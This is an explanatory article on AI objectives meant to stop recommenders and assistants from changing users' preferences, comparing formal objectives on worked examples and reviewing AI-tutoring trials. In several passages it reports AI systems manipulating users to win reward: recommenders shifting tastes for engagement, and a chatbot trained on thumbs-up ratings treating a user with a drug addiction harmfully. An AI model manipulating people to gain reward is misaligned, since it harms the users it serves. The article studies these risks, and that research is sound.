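# Beneficial influence forbidden by objectives that block preference change

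## Why would an AI's objective block changes in people's preferences?

An influence-blocking objective is a goal for an AI system that discourages or prevents the system from changing what people want. Designers propose such goals mainly to protect against manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it works or what it is for (accounts differ on exactly what makes it wrong). The usual example is a recommender system, which picks the next video or article on a platform, because what it shows people affects what they later like. Chatbots and AI assistants raise the same worry. Some of these objectives remove the system's incentive to change people's preferences, while others penalize or forbid such changes.

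### How a system gains by changing its users

In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI systems, a program tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. For a video recommender, the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 for a skipped video. The objective is the rule that turns a whole run of rewards into a single score, usually by adding them up. A policy specifies an action for every situation the system could meet, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected score. The planning horizon is the number of steps the score covers. With a horizon of one step, a recommender's choice is scored only on the next click, while with a horizon of a thousand it is also scored on how it affects much later clicks.

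When a recommender is trained for long-term engagement, its score depends on the user's future tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe this kind of training as a growing trend and note that some tastes are easier to serve than others. The platform may have more content for them, or a strong taste may produce more clicks than a weak one. A policy that moves users towards those tastes gets more clicks later, even if nobody programmed it to move them. Engagement scores don't measure this change, so a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as a success if the user kept clicking.

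In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained with reinforcement learning made the simulated users' preferences converge on a single point. A short-horizon recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed fairly spread out and, if anything, drifted the other way. However, the simulated users followed a model of preference change from earlier research, and the researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders shift preferences this way on real platforms.

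The same problem arises with AI assistants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier. If the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may score better than encouraging good habits every day, and the assistant would then end up supporting her routine unhealthy eating. The case is awkward because Alice really is satisfied at the end.

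Alice is invented, but there is also some experimental evidence. In a conference talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) described taking a safety-trained chatbot and training it further to win thumbs-up ratings from users. The reward went up, but in rare cases the chatbot behaved harmfully. His example was a conversation with a user whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction.

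### A model in which people can change

The standard model behind reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. That leaves no room for a person who comes to want something else. Carroll and colleagues therefore put a family of reward functions in its place and named the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person;
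- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ;
- A, the actions open to the AI;
- T, the transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function R_θ for each θ, which gives the value that a person in that cognitive state would put on an action and its result.

A cognitive state includes not only preferences but everything in a person that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, such as beliefs and emotions. It is defined this broadly because existing methods for learning reward functions from human feedback don't separate tastes from passing moods or mistaken beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to count a change of belief as a change in someone's reward function, but they expect that designers will often be unable to distinguish the two.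 An objective that protects θ from change may therefore protect false beliefs too.

Each θ has its own reward function, so one action in one situation can have a low value for the person as they are now and a high value for the person they would become. The model doesn't specify whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single true reward function behind the shifting ones, and they argue that designers couldn't access it even if it existed. Human feedback is biased and inconsistent over time, no known method reliably removes the bias, and designers can't consult the calm, fully informed version of the person who would give perfect feedback. Treating θ as part of the world state and writing a single reward function that depends on it doesn't solve the problem, because the designer still has to decide which θ evaluates which moment.

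Influence needs a point of comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. People change without any help from an AI, so the model describes their development under inaction as a probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

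where H is the horizon. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If even one of the top-scoring policies leaves the person's development as it would have been, there is no incentive in this sense.

The definition is morally neutral, so a chemistry lesson can count as influence just as propaganda can. Preventing a change also counts. If Alice would have lost her taste for fast food on her own, an assistant that preserves it has influenced her. Side effects count too, since an objective can reward something unrelated to the person and still favour only policies that happen to change them. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made the definition this broad because side effects can also do harm. The comparison with doing nothing is the weak point, because a recommender has to show something and it isn't obvious what doing nothing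 would mean for it. In their 2022 study, they used random recommendations as a stand-in.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the simplest example in the 2024 paper, a man named Bob has two possible cognitive states. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy content, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In the natural state, Bob values the system's inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. In the influenced state, he values inaction at −100 and the content at +100.

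Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show him them, even if he stopped being one. No policy is best under both reward functions, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous.

Real-time reward is one way of settling whose view counts. It scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment:

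U = Σ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The thought behind it is that the person living through a moment is the right judge of it. Recommenders that add up clicks come close to this objective in practice, since each click comes from the user as they are at the time. Applied to Bob, it gives these running totals:

| Steps covered by the score | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
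| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The first conspiracy video scores −100 because Bob is still in his natural state, but he has been influenced by the time he sees the later ones, so each of those scores +100. By the third step the total is higher than it would be under inaction, and for any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to show Bob conspiracy videos throughout. Real-time reward therefore gives the system an incentive to influence Bob.

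The sum counts Bob's objection at full strength, but only once. Making the objection stronger only delays the point at which influence scores higher than inaction. If natural Bob valued the first exposure at −1,000, that point would come at the thirteenth step. One could let his objection grow with the horizon so that it always outweighed what followed. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two would keep trying to exceed each other forever.

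A committed defender of real-time reward can accept the result and argue that, if the numbers are right, converting Bob is correct because he gets one bad moment and a great many good ones. This defence assumes that the values of different moments add up to the value of a stretch of life, and that the evaluations of Bob's two selves lie on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues point out that both assumptions are contested. The incentive does not depend on the details of Bob's story.

 

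Carroll and colleagues proved a general result for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward attainable after the change is higher than the best average attainable without it, real-time reward creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. The cost of the change comes once, and the higher average comes at every step afterwards. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the logic is the same.)

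One possible remedy is a short planning horizon, and a horizon of two steps would protect Bob. A short horizon does worse with clickbait, because the clicks come at once and the user is disillusioned only later, beyond the horizon. It also prevents a system from learning any influence that takes more steps than the system plans over, which rules out patiently teaching a difficult concept as well as patient manipulation.

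### Why designers would rather remove the incentive

Another remedy would be to specify which preferences are good and reward the system for encouraging them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, want to avoid what they call "the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable". They would rather the system had no systematic incentive to shape preferences.

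Their argument depends on what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is subtle, meaning designers struggle to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Their example is a person's political beliefs. There may be no correct ethical ranking of political beliefs, or it may be unethical to write one into a machine. Even where a ranking is possible, people may not trust the designers to describe it. If the system has no incentive to change anyone's political beliefs, its designers don't have to specify which beliefs are correct.

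Farquhar and colleagues distinguish this aim from keeping people as they are. A system with no incentive to change someone may still change them by accident, so it is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning robust against influence that isn't aimed at it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions, but they present this as a hypothesis and admit that stability is hard to prove.

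Similar caution led Carroll and colleagues, in the 2022 study, to penalise some preference changes directly. They reasoned that nobody can list all the good ways for a person's preferences to develop, but that a recommender that stays close to a few trusted ones shouldn't do too much harm. They accepted that the penalty would also fall on some safe policies.

### Teachers and therapists change people too

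Blocking beneficial influence is a serious drawback, because people often seek out influence. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Their second example has the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she values nudges at +100, including those she will get when she is tired and doesn't want them.

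Many people who would keep the conspiracy content away from Bob would let the trainer nudge Diana to exercise, although Carroll and colleagues note that this may be paternalistic, since she might have good reason to want some peace. An objective that works only from the states, transitions and rewards must treat the two cases alike, so if it blocks the influence on Bob, it also blocks the nudge to Diana. One can object that the model is incomplete and should include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle but expect that eliciting all the morally relevant information from people will be very hard in practice.

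Human institutions shape preferences openly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, trace the idea to Aristotle, who argued that moral education should train desire through habit. They also find it in democratic theory, which gives institutions the job of developing tolerance and fairness. Public health services try to weaken the desire to smoke or take drugs, on the grounds that misinformation and addiction helped create it.

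An objective that blocks changes in θ puts five goods of this kind at risk:

- teaching, which changes what people know and quite often what interests them;
- correcting factual mistakes, since beliefs are part of θ and a corrected belief can reverse someone's view of what the AI should do;
- good arguments, which can leave a person's facts as they were and still change what the person thinks is worth caring about;
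- help with addiction, where weakening a desire is the whole purpose;
- growth that the person endorses, such as the healthier life that Alice asked for.

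## Which objectives forbid helpful influence, and which only leave it unrewarded?

Objectives that block preference change differ in how much good influence they prevent. Some leave changes in the person out of the score, so the system isn't rewarded for changing anyone but may still do so for other reasons. Others penalize or limit change. The strictest objectives forbid any policy that changes the person, however much good it would do. Someone who wants help changing may still benefit from a system that gets no credit for helping, but not from one that is forbidden to change them.

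An invented smoker called Sam makes the differences easy to calculate.

### Sam and the coach

Sam interacts with an AI assistant for five steps. At each step the assistant can coach him to give up cigarettes or do nothing. Coaching puts him in the state "quit" and doing nothing puts him in the state "craving", whichever state he was in before. He starts out craving. In both states he scores inaction at 0. When craving, he finds coaching a nuisance and scores each step of it at −1, but once he has quit, he is glad of it and scores each step at +5.

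Real-time reward, which scores each step by Sam's state at that step, gives −1 for the first coaching step and +5 for each of the other four. The total is 19, compared with 0 for inaction, so the assistant coaches.

Final reward lets the person at the end of the interaction judge all of it:

U = Σ R_{θ_H}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here θ_H is the state after the last step. If the assistant coaches throughout, Sam finishes in the quit state and scores all five steps at +5, for a total of 25. A short horizon gives no protection, because after a single coaching step Sam already scores that step at +5. This objective is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings comes close to it. Raters compare responses only after reading them, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have swayed them.

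### Leaving the change out of the score

The most direct way to remove the gain is to let the person as they were at the start judge everything. This is initial reward:

U = Σ R_{θ₀}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Craving Sam now rates all five coaching steps, for a total of −5, so the assistant leaves him alone. The total excludes Quit Sam's approval. A developer does something similar by learning a user's preferences once and then training a system on that fixed record. The 2024 paper gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developer learns his preferences. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would later question them.

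Natural-shifts reward allows for the fact that people change by themselves. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step without the AI:

U = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Without the assistant, Sam would have kept craving, so the total is again −5. If he had been about to quit anyway, the Sam who had quit would score the later steps. The assistant would coach him during those steps, too late to help him quit.

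Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route. A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state, which for Sam is his attitude to smoking. The designer picks a default action and works out how the delicate state would develop under it. The objective then scores every other action as if the delicate state had developed in that way. Up to a constant, the value of an action a is

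U(a, π, Z_ā)

where π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the course the delicate state would take under the default.

Finding Z_ā is the hard part. Designers can simulate a policy they trust, apply a rule of thumb for how the state usually develops, or hold the state at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues expect that designers will need some approximation, because experiments alone can't identify effects of this kind over more than one step. If designers hold the state at its present value, craving Sam scores all five coaching steps and the total is again −5.

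A system whose objective holds the state fixed can still respond to changes that have already happened. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in to earn 10, while a path-specific agent takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Similarly, if a friend persuaded Sam to quit, an assistant with a path-specific objective would start from his new state and coach him. Under initial reward, it would go by his old preferences and do nothing.

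Myopic reward scores only the current step, using the person's current state, E[R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], and ignores all later benefits and harms. Sam's current craving state gives coaching −1, so the assistant never starts it.

### If Sam already wants to quit

Suppose instead that craving Sam wants to give up smoking and scores each coaching step at +2, with everything else unchanged. Coaching now totals 10 under initial reward, natural-shifts reward and the fixed-state path-specific objective, and its first step earns +2 under myopic reward, so the assistant coaches under all four. These objectives prevent the assistant from earning reward through the preference change itself, but they don't forbid influence. Whether the assistant influences Sam depends on whether the unchanged Sam likes what it does.

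Other activities can easily displace this kind of help. Suppose the assistant could also recommend films, which Sam scores at +3 a step in either state and which don't change his state. Under initial reward, five films score 15 and five coaching sessions score 10, so the assistant recommends films and Sam goes on smoking, although he wanted to stop. Real-time reward favours coaching by 22 to 15 because it includes how much Sam values the coaching after he has quit. An AI tutor would have the same problem under initial reward, because a lesson would earn credit for what the pupil thinks of it now but none for the interest it creates.

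Path-specific objectives can also preserve helpful influence, because designers decide what counts as delicate. If designers protect only political opinions, the objective treats Sam's craving like any other part of the world, and coaching scores the same as it does under real-time reward. However, the assistant then has a reason to shape his cravings in whatever direction increases its reward, which happens to be good for him in this case.

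### Influence as a side effect

An objective that ignores changes in a person's preferences doesn't prevent those changes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he comes to hate it and scores each further step of that life at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant still pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, because every step is scored by the preferences he started with. Natural-shifts reward has the same effect, since Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

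Initial reward can also give a system a reason to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, in which a robot helps a human who comes to like whichever job they do. The human starts out caring only about delivering soup and the game score. While wandering across the kitchen, they could easily put an onion in a pot, which would raise the score. But then they would start to enjoy handling onions and want to do more of it, which counts as a loss by their original preferences. The robot's best policy is therefore to keep the human away from the onions.

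This happens because initial reward fixes only the preferences used to judge outcomes. A person whose preferences change also acts differently, and the results of those actions still affect the score. A path-specific objective excludes those results too, so it removes a reason to keep people as they are as well as a reason to change them.

Side effects remain, and Farquhar and colleagues measured some in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users came back more often after good recommendations and grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as ordinary, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to reshape tastes. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences. Accuracy stayed about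 the same, and loyalty developed much as before.

The drift didn't stop, though. Even completely random recommendations shifted users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster because they kept showing people the same topics. This result follows partly from the simulation's assumption that exposure always increases interest. Farquhar and colleagues had no measure of whether users were better off with less drift, and said that, as designers, they didn't really understand what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

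### Putting a price or a limit on change

A penalty makes the system pay for changing someone even when the person welcomes the change. In its simplest form it subtracts a fixed amount λ from real-time reward for every state of Sam's that differs from what it would have been without the assistant. Five coaching steps produce five changed states, counting the one after the last step, so the score for coaching is 19 − 5λ. Coaching stops paying at λ = 3.8. If Sam wants to quit, the score is 22 − 5λ and coaching stops paying at λ = 4.4. (Coaching for fewer steps doesn't help, because shorter programmes stop paying at a lower λ.)

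A penalty between 3.8 and 4.4 would therefore block the coaching Sam doesn't want and allow the coaching he does. That gap shrinks as the interaction gets longer, because Sam's wish to quit affects only the score of the first step. Over fifty steps the thresholds are 4.88 and 4.94, and no designer could set a penalty precisely enough to fall between them, especially when the scores are estimates.

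The penalty that Carroll and colleagues used in their 2022 study of recommenders is more discriminating. It depends on how far a policy π departs from the few trusted ways for preferences to develop, which they called "safe shifts":

D = Σₜ E[r̂ₜ(uₜ^π) − r̂ₜ(uₜ^safe)]

In this formula, r̂ₜ is the value of the item the user picks under policy π. In the first term, that value is measured by the preferences the user has under π, and in the second by the preferences they would have had under a safe shift. D is large when users like the items they pick mainly because the system has changed them. The researchers used two safe shifts. One kept the user's initial preferences, and the other followed the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. They didn't rely on initial preferences alone because a system that only minimised distance from those would act to keep users'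 preferences the same.

In training, they added the two safe valuations to the ordinary engagement score:

r̂ₜ(uₜ^π) + ν₁ r̂ₜ(u₀) + ν₂ r̂ₜ(uₜ^random)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe valuations count. If we use inaction in place of random recommendations for Sam, both safe valuations come from craving Sam, and coaching scores 19 − 5(ν₁ + ν₂). With both weights at 1, as in the 2022 simulation, the score is 9 and the assistant still coaches. It stops when the weights add up to more than 3.8. But if Sam wants to quit, the safe valuations also favour coaching. The score becomes 22 + 10(ν₁ + ν₂), and no positive weights make the assistant stop. This penalty applies only to changes that leave Sam liking things he would otherwise have disliked, while a flat penalty applies to every change.

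The 2022 simulation gives some idea of how much the penalty reduces engagement. Average engagement over a run was 7.49 for a recommender trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.28 for one trained with the penalty. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, although it is almost 30 per cent. With the penalty, the value of the recommendations by users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the sum of all three valuations rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The higher sum is not very surprising, because the penalised system was trained to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues also set up the simulation so that an ordinary recommender would gain by shifting preferences.

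These figures measure only the loss in engagement. The simulation didn't count any preference change as good, so it can't show how much good influence the penalty would block. Carroll and colleagues had accepted that the penalty would apply to some safe policies.

Kanwal and Tran set a limit on change instead of a price. They measure how far the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π lie from their expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

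Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The designer chooses the distance measure d. Δ(t) may not exceed a cap δ_max at any time, and its total over the whole interaction must stay within an influence budget B. The budget's effect depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline in education, and they admit that comparison with no intervention isn't enough where someone's existing path involves addiction.

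They describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula as written limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any moment, however gradually they got there. A student who learned a little each week would eventually reach that limit.

If the distance between craving and quit is 1, coaching Sam throughout uses up a budget of 5. With a budget of 2, the assistant can coach him for two steps, after which he goes back to craving. This happens in both versions of Sam's case, whether or not he wanted to quit. A limit on average influence can also favour changing some people completely. The formula compares expected preferences, so an assistant could stay within the budget of 2 by coaching a randomly chosen 40 per cent of its users throughout and ignoring the others. In the version where Sam dislikes coaching, this would give an average real-time reward of 7.6, compared with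 4 for coaching everybody for two steps.

### Ruling out change altogether

Constrained real-time reward is the strictest of these objectives. The system maximises real-time reward, but it may use only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the AI:

maximise E[Σ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | inaction)

Any coaching before the last step changes a state in this sequence, so the assistant may not do it, even when Sam wants to quit. The formula has a small loophole, because the sequence stops at the state in which Sam rates the last step. Coaching at the fifth and last step changes only the state after that, so the assistant could coach a willing Sam once and collect +2. If the constraint also applies to that final state, the assistant can't coach Sam at all.

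In a more complex example, the assistant could still do things that don't change Sam's cognitive state. But it's hard to find many, because that state includes his beliefs. Telling Sam that his train is late would break the rule if it changed what he thought of the assistant's next suggestion.

Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy under the constraint in most of their examples. Diana's personal trainer never nudges her to exercise, and Derek's assistant never encourages him to write. In the clickbait example the system shows ordinary news, which the researchers counted as inaction. They judged these outcomes acceptable, or roughly so, in every case, which counts in the constraint's favour. However, they invented the examples mainly to show how objectives go wrong, and few include influence that most people would clearly want. The results therefore show that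 the constraint can reduce a system to inaction, but not how much good would be lost in practice.

### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues doubted that designers could specify which influence is legitimate, but they didn't want to block all of it. Their own proposal asks whether the person would be better off with the system than without it, according to every cognitive state the person could reach. The expected value of a policy π according to state θ is

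EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

and a policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

Inaction always passes this test, so passing it doesn't guarantee any benefit. ParetoUD also requires the system to pick a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good according to every state and better according to at least one.

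When Sam finds coaching a nuisance, five steps of it are worth −5 by craving Sam's preferences and 25 by quit Sam's. The negative value is enough to rule it out, so the assistant does nothing. When he wants to quit, the values are 10 and 25. Both are positive, and full coaching is the best policy by either set of preferences, so the assistant coaches. ParetoUD therefore permits a change in Sam that the constraint forbids.

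This objective is attractive because no possible version of the person comes out worse than if the system had never existed. Carroll and colleagues note that all the other objectives they compared can leave some version worse off. The drawback is that the size of an objection doesn't matter. If craving Sam scored coaching at −0.01 a step and quit Sam scored it at +1,000, the assistant would still do nothing. Real people can be in many different moods, and every additional state brings another possible veto, even if the assistant's chosen policy would never put the person in that state. For example, if the assistant could make Sam irritable by nagging, and irritable Sam scored coaching at −1, it couldn't coach even the Sam who wants to quit.

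Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend inaction in real situations, making alignment trivial. Carroll and colleagues also see its conservatism as the main drawback. They reply that if no action is unambiguously good, the designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. That seems reasonable for a new recommender feature, but less so for addiction treatment, where reluctance is often part of the condition.

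ParetoUD can also permit influence that many people would dislike. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD leads the system to do this because each possible Charlie scores the result at least as high as inaction. Yet the anxious Charlie, who now thinks he should drink three, scores his situation at −5, whereas the original Charlie scored his at −1. Carroll and colleagues thought it hard to say whether this outcome was acceptable. Their test compares results and doesn't take into account whether the system achieved them by frightening someone.

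### The same numbers with a different story

The table gives the score for coaching Sam throughout and what the assistant does. Inaction scores 0 in every row.

| Objective | Sam finds coaching a nuisance | Sam wants to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 19: coaches | 22: coaches |
| Final reward | 25: coaches | 25: coaches |
| Initial reward | −5: does nothing | 10: coaches |
| Natural-shifts reward | −5: does nothing | 10: coaches |
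| Path-specific, fixed state | −5: does nothing | 10: coaches |
| Myopic reward | −1 at the first step: does nothing | 2 at the first step: coaches |
| Real-time reward with flat penalty λ | 19 − 5λ: coaches if λ is below 3.8 | 22 − 5λ: coaches if λ is below 4.4 |
| ParetoUD | −5 and 25: does nothing | 10 and 25: coaches |
| Constrained real-time reward | does nothing | does nothing |

The middle column has the same structure as the case of Bob and the conspiracy videos. Replacing "coaching" with "conspiracy videos", "craving" with "unconvinced" and "quit" with "convinced" would leave every number in the column unchanged. As with Diana, an objective cannot both protect Bob and help Sam.

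The right-hand column, where the person wants the influence from the start, can't show that the influence is helpful, because the same numbers also fit a much worse case. Suppose someone who has never smoked is curious about it and scores free cigarettes at +2 a step, then at +5 once he is hooked. Every objective in the table except the constraint and a sufficiently heavy flat penalty would lead the system to hand out cigarettes. ParetoUD would classify them as unambiguously desirable. The +2 means only that the person agrees to what the system is doing, and people agree to many things that are bad for them.

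The example leaves out a third state, in which the smoker is ill and wishes he had never started. If the model included that state, his preferences in it would veto the cigarettes under ParetoUD. To include it, the designer has to know that the state exists and estimate how the smoker would score things in it. ParetoUD was supposed to spare designers from deciding which influence is good, but they still make much of that decision when they choose which states to include.

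Even an accurate +2 is ambiguous. Sam might give coaching that score because he enjoys the conversation, or because he wants to become someone who doesn't crave cigarettes. The model can't distinguish these reasons because its reward functions evaluate the system's actions and their results, but not the change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that letting people evaluate such changes directly might give a better account of which influence is legitimate.

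In a single known case, a designer can choose the objective that gives the right answer. Sam's doctor would probably choose one that lets the assistant coach him. The choice is harder for a system that applies one general rule to many kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of social media, where any choice of content affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and designers would have to decide for each of these whether the system should encourage a change, discourage it or try not to influence it.

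## What good effects are at stake, and how large are they?

Sam's scores are invented, so they can't show how much people would lose if AI systems stopped changing them. Randomised trials can show this for some kinds of influence. Researchers randomly assign people to an AI system or a control group and compare the groups afterwards. The control group serves much the same purpose as inaction in Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence. There are many such trials of teaching and some on false beliefs and depression, but there is much less evidence on addiction, moral argument and personal growth.

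### Teaching

Teaching changes what a student knows and can do. Most trials measure this change with a test that students take without AI, and often report the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of a quarter of an SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied maths, data and business subjects. The instructors built their own AI tools, such as practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with further questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared how much each group's exam results had changed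 from earlier years. Scores rose 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be slight or very large. The trial can't show which tools worked, because the average class used them for three purposes, and few classes ran them more than once.

Two school trials found gains of similar size. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built half their maths lessons around Google's chatbot for eight weeks. Among 1,763 students, the classes with the chatbot gained 0.258 SD more than the others. Students who were already good at maths gained most. Google was testing its own product, although an outside organisation wrote and ran the exams. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD in a British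 trial of a science tutor called Medly, but almost a third of the students never took the final test, and more of these were in the control group.

The effect was much smaller where the AI waited for students to ask. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on the Khan Academy website, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, available beside each exercise. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what the same practice achieves without an AI tutor. Nearly all tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Khan Academy later redesigned the tutor to start by itself. A rule that let an AI help only on request could miss the people who most need help, since they may not ask for it.

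AI tutors can match human ones over short periods. In *StudentBench* (2026), by Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2,383 students took a practice version of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. They then spent an hour working with an AI tutor, working with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. The AI groups improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the video group, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Overall, their gains were statistically equivalent to those of students with human tutors, though not on the verbal test alone. Students took the second test straight after the session, so the study didn't measure whether the learning lasted.

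There is some evidence that the learning gain from AI lasts at least briefly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI while studying added 7.2 percentage points to test scores, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The researchers warn that people with AI access were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the immediate gain may not be learning.

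Human tutoring raises results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, according to the research that Oreopoulos and Low review, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year. The Khan Academy programme cost about $15. At that price, even a small effect could add up to a lot of learning across a school system.

### What teaching needs from the objective

In most of these trials, instructors decided what the AI should teach by writing the prompts or planning the lessons, so the software didn't have to work out for itself how to change anyone. The results therefore give some idea of how much good would be lost if influence were banned, but very little idea of how much would be lost if it merely went unrewarded.

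*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The system it describes estimates how well a student has mastered a topic, simulates many sequences of exercises, and picks the next exercise from the sequence with the best simulated performance. The system's objective rewards a change in the student, so it has an influence incentive by design. In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, half the students got exercises chosen this way and half worked through a fixed series from easy to hard. Both groups had the same chatbot to help them. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive exercises scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without AI.

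These students would have lost roughly 0.15 SD if the designers had removed the planning and kept everything else. A ban on changing the students would also have taken away whatever the chatbot and the fixed exercises taught them, which the trial didn't measure. One course isn't enough to establish how large either loss is in general, but it suggests that designers can remove the incentive to influence students and still have a useful tutor.

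Removing the incentive doesn't make a system harmless, though. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high-school maths students either an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 or a tutoring version with instructions designed to protect learning. A control group had no AI. The Hechinger Report describes four 90-minute practice sessions, each on a topic that teachers had just reviewed and followed by a test. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. But once the AI was taken away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than the control group. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

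The ordinary chatbot weakened students' maths by giving them the answers they asked for, which led them to practise less. This influence was an unintended side effect, so removing the reward for changing people wouldn't stop it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found the same pattern in adults after about a quarter of an hour. In their second experiment, 585 people practised fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then did three problems alone. Those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent in the control group. They also skipped slightly more problems, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. (It was larger in the first experiment, where the rule for excluding participants may have exaggerated it.)

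How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use it, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference, though the two groups had done about equally well on a pretest. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) provides weaker evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse in supervised tests on the kind of maths problem that chatbots solve easily. Other changes over those years could have contributed.

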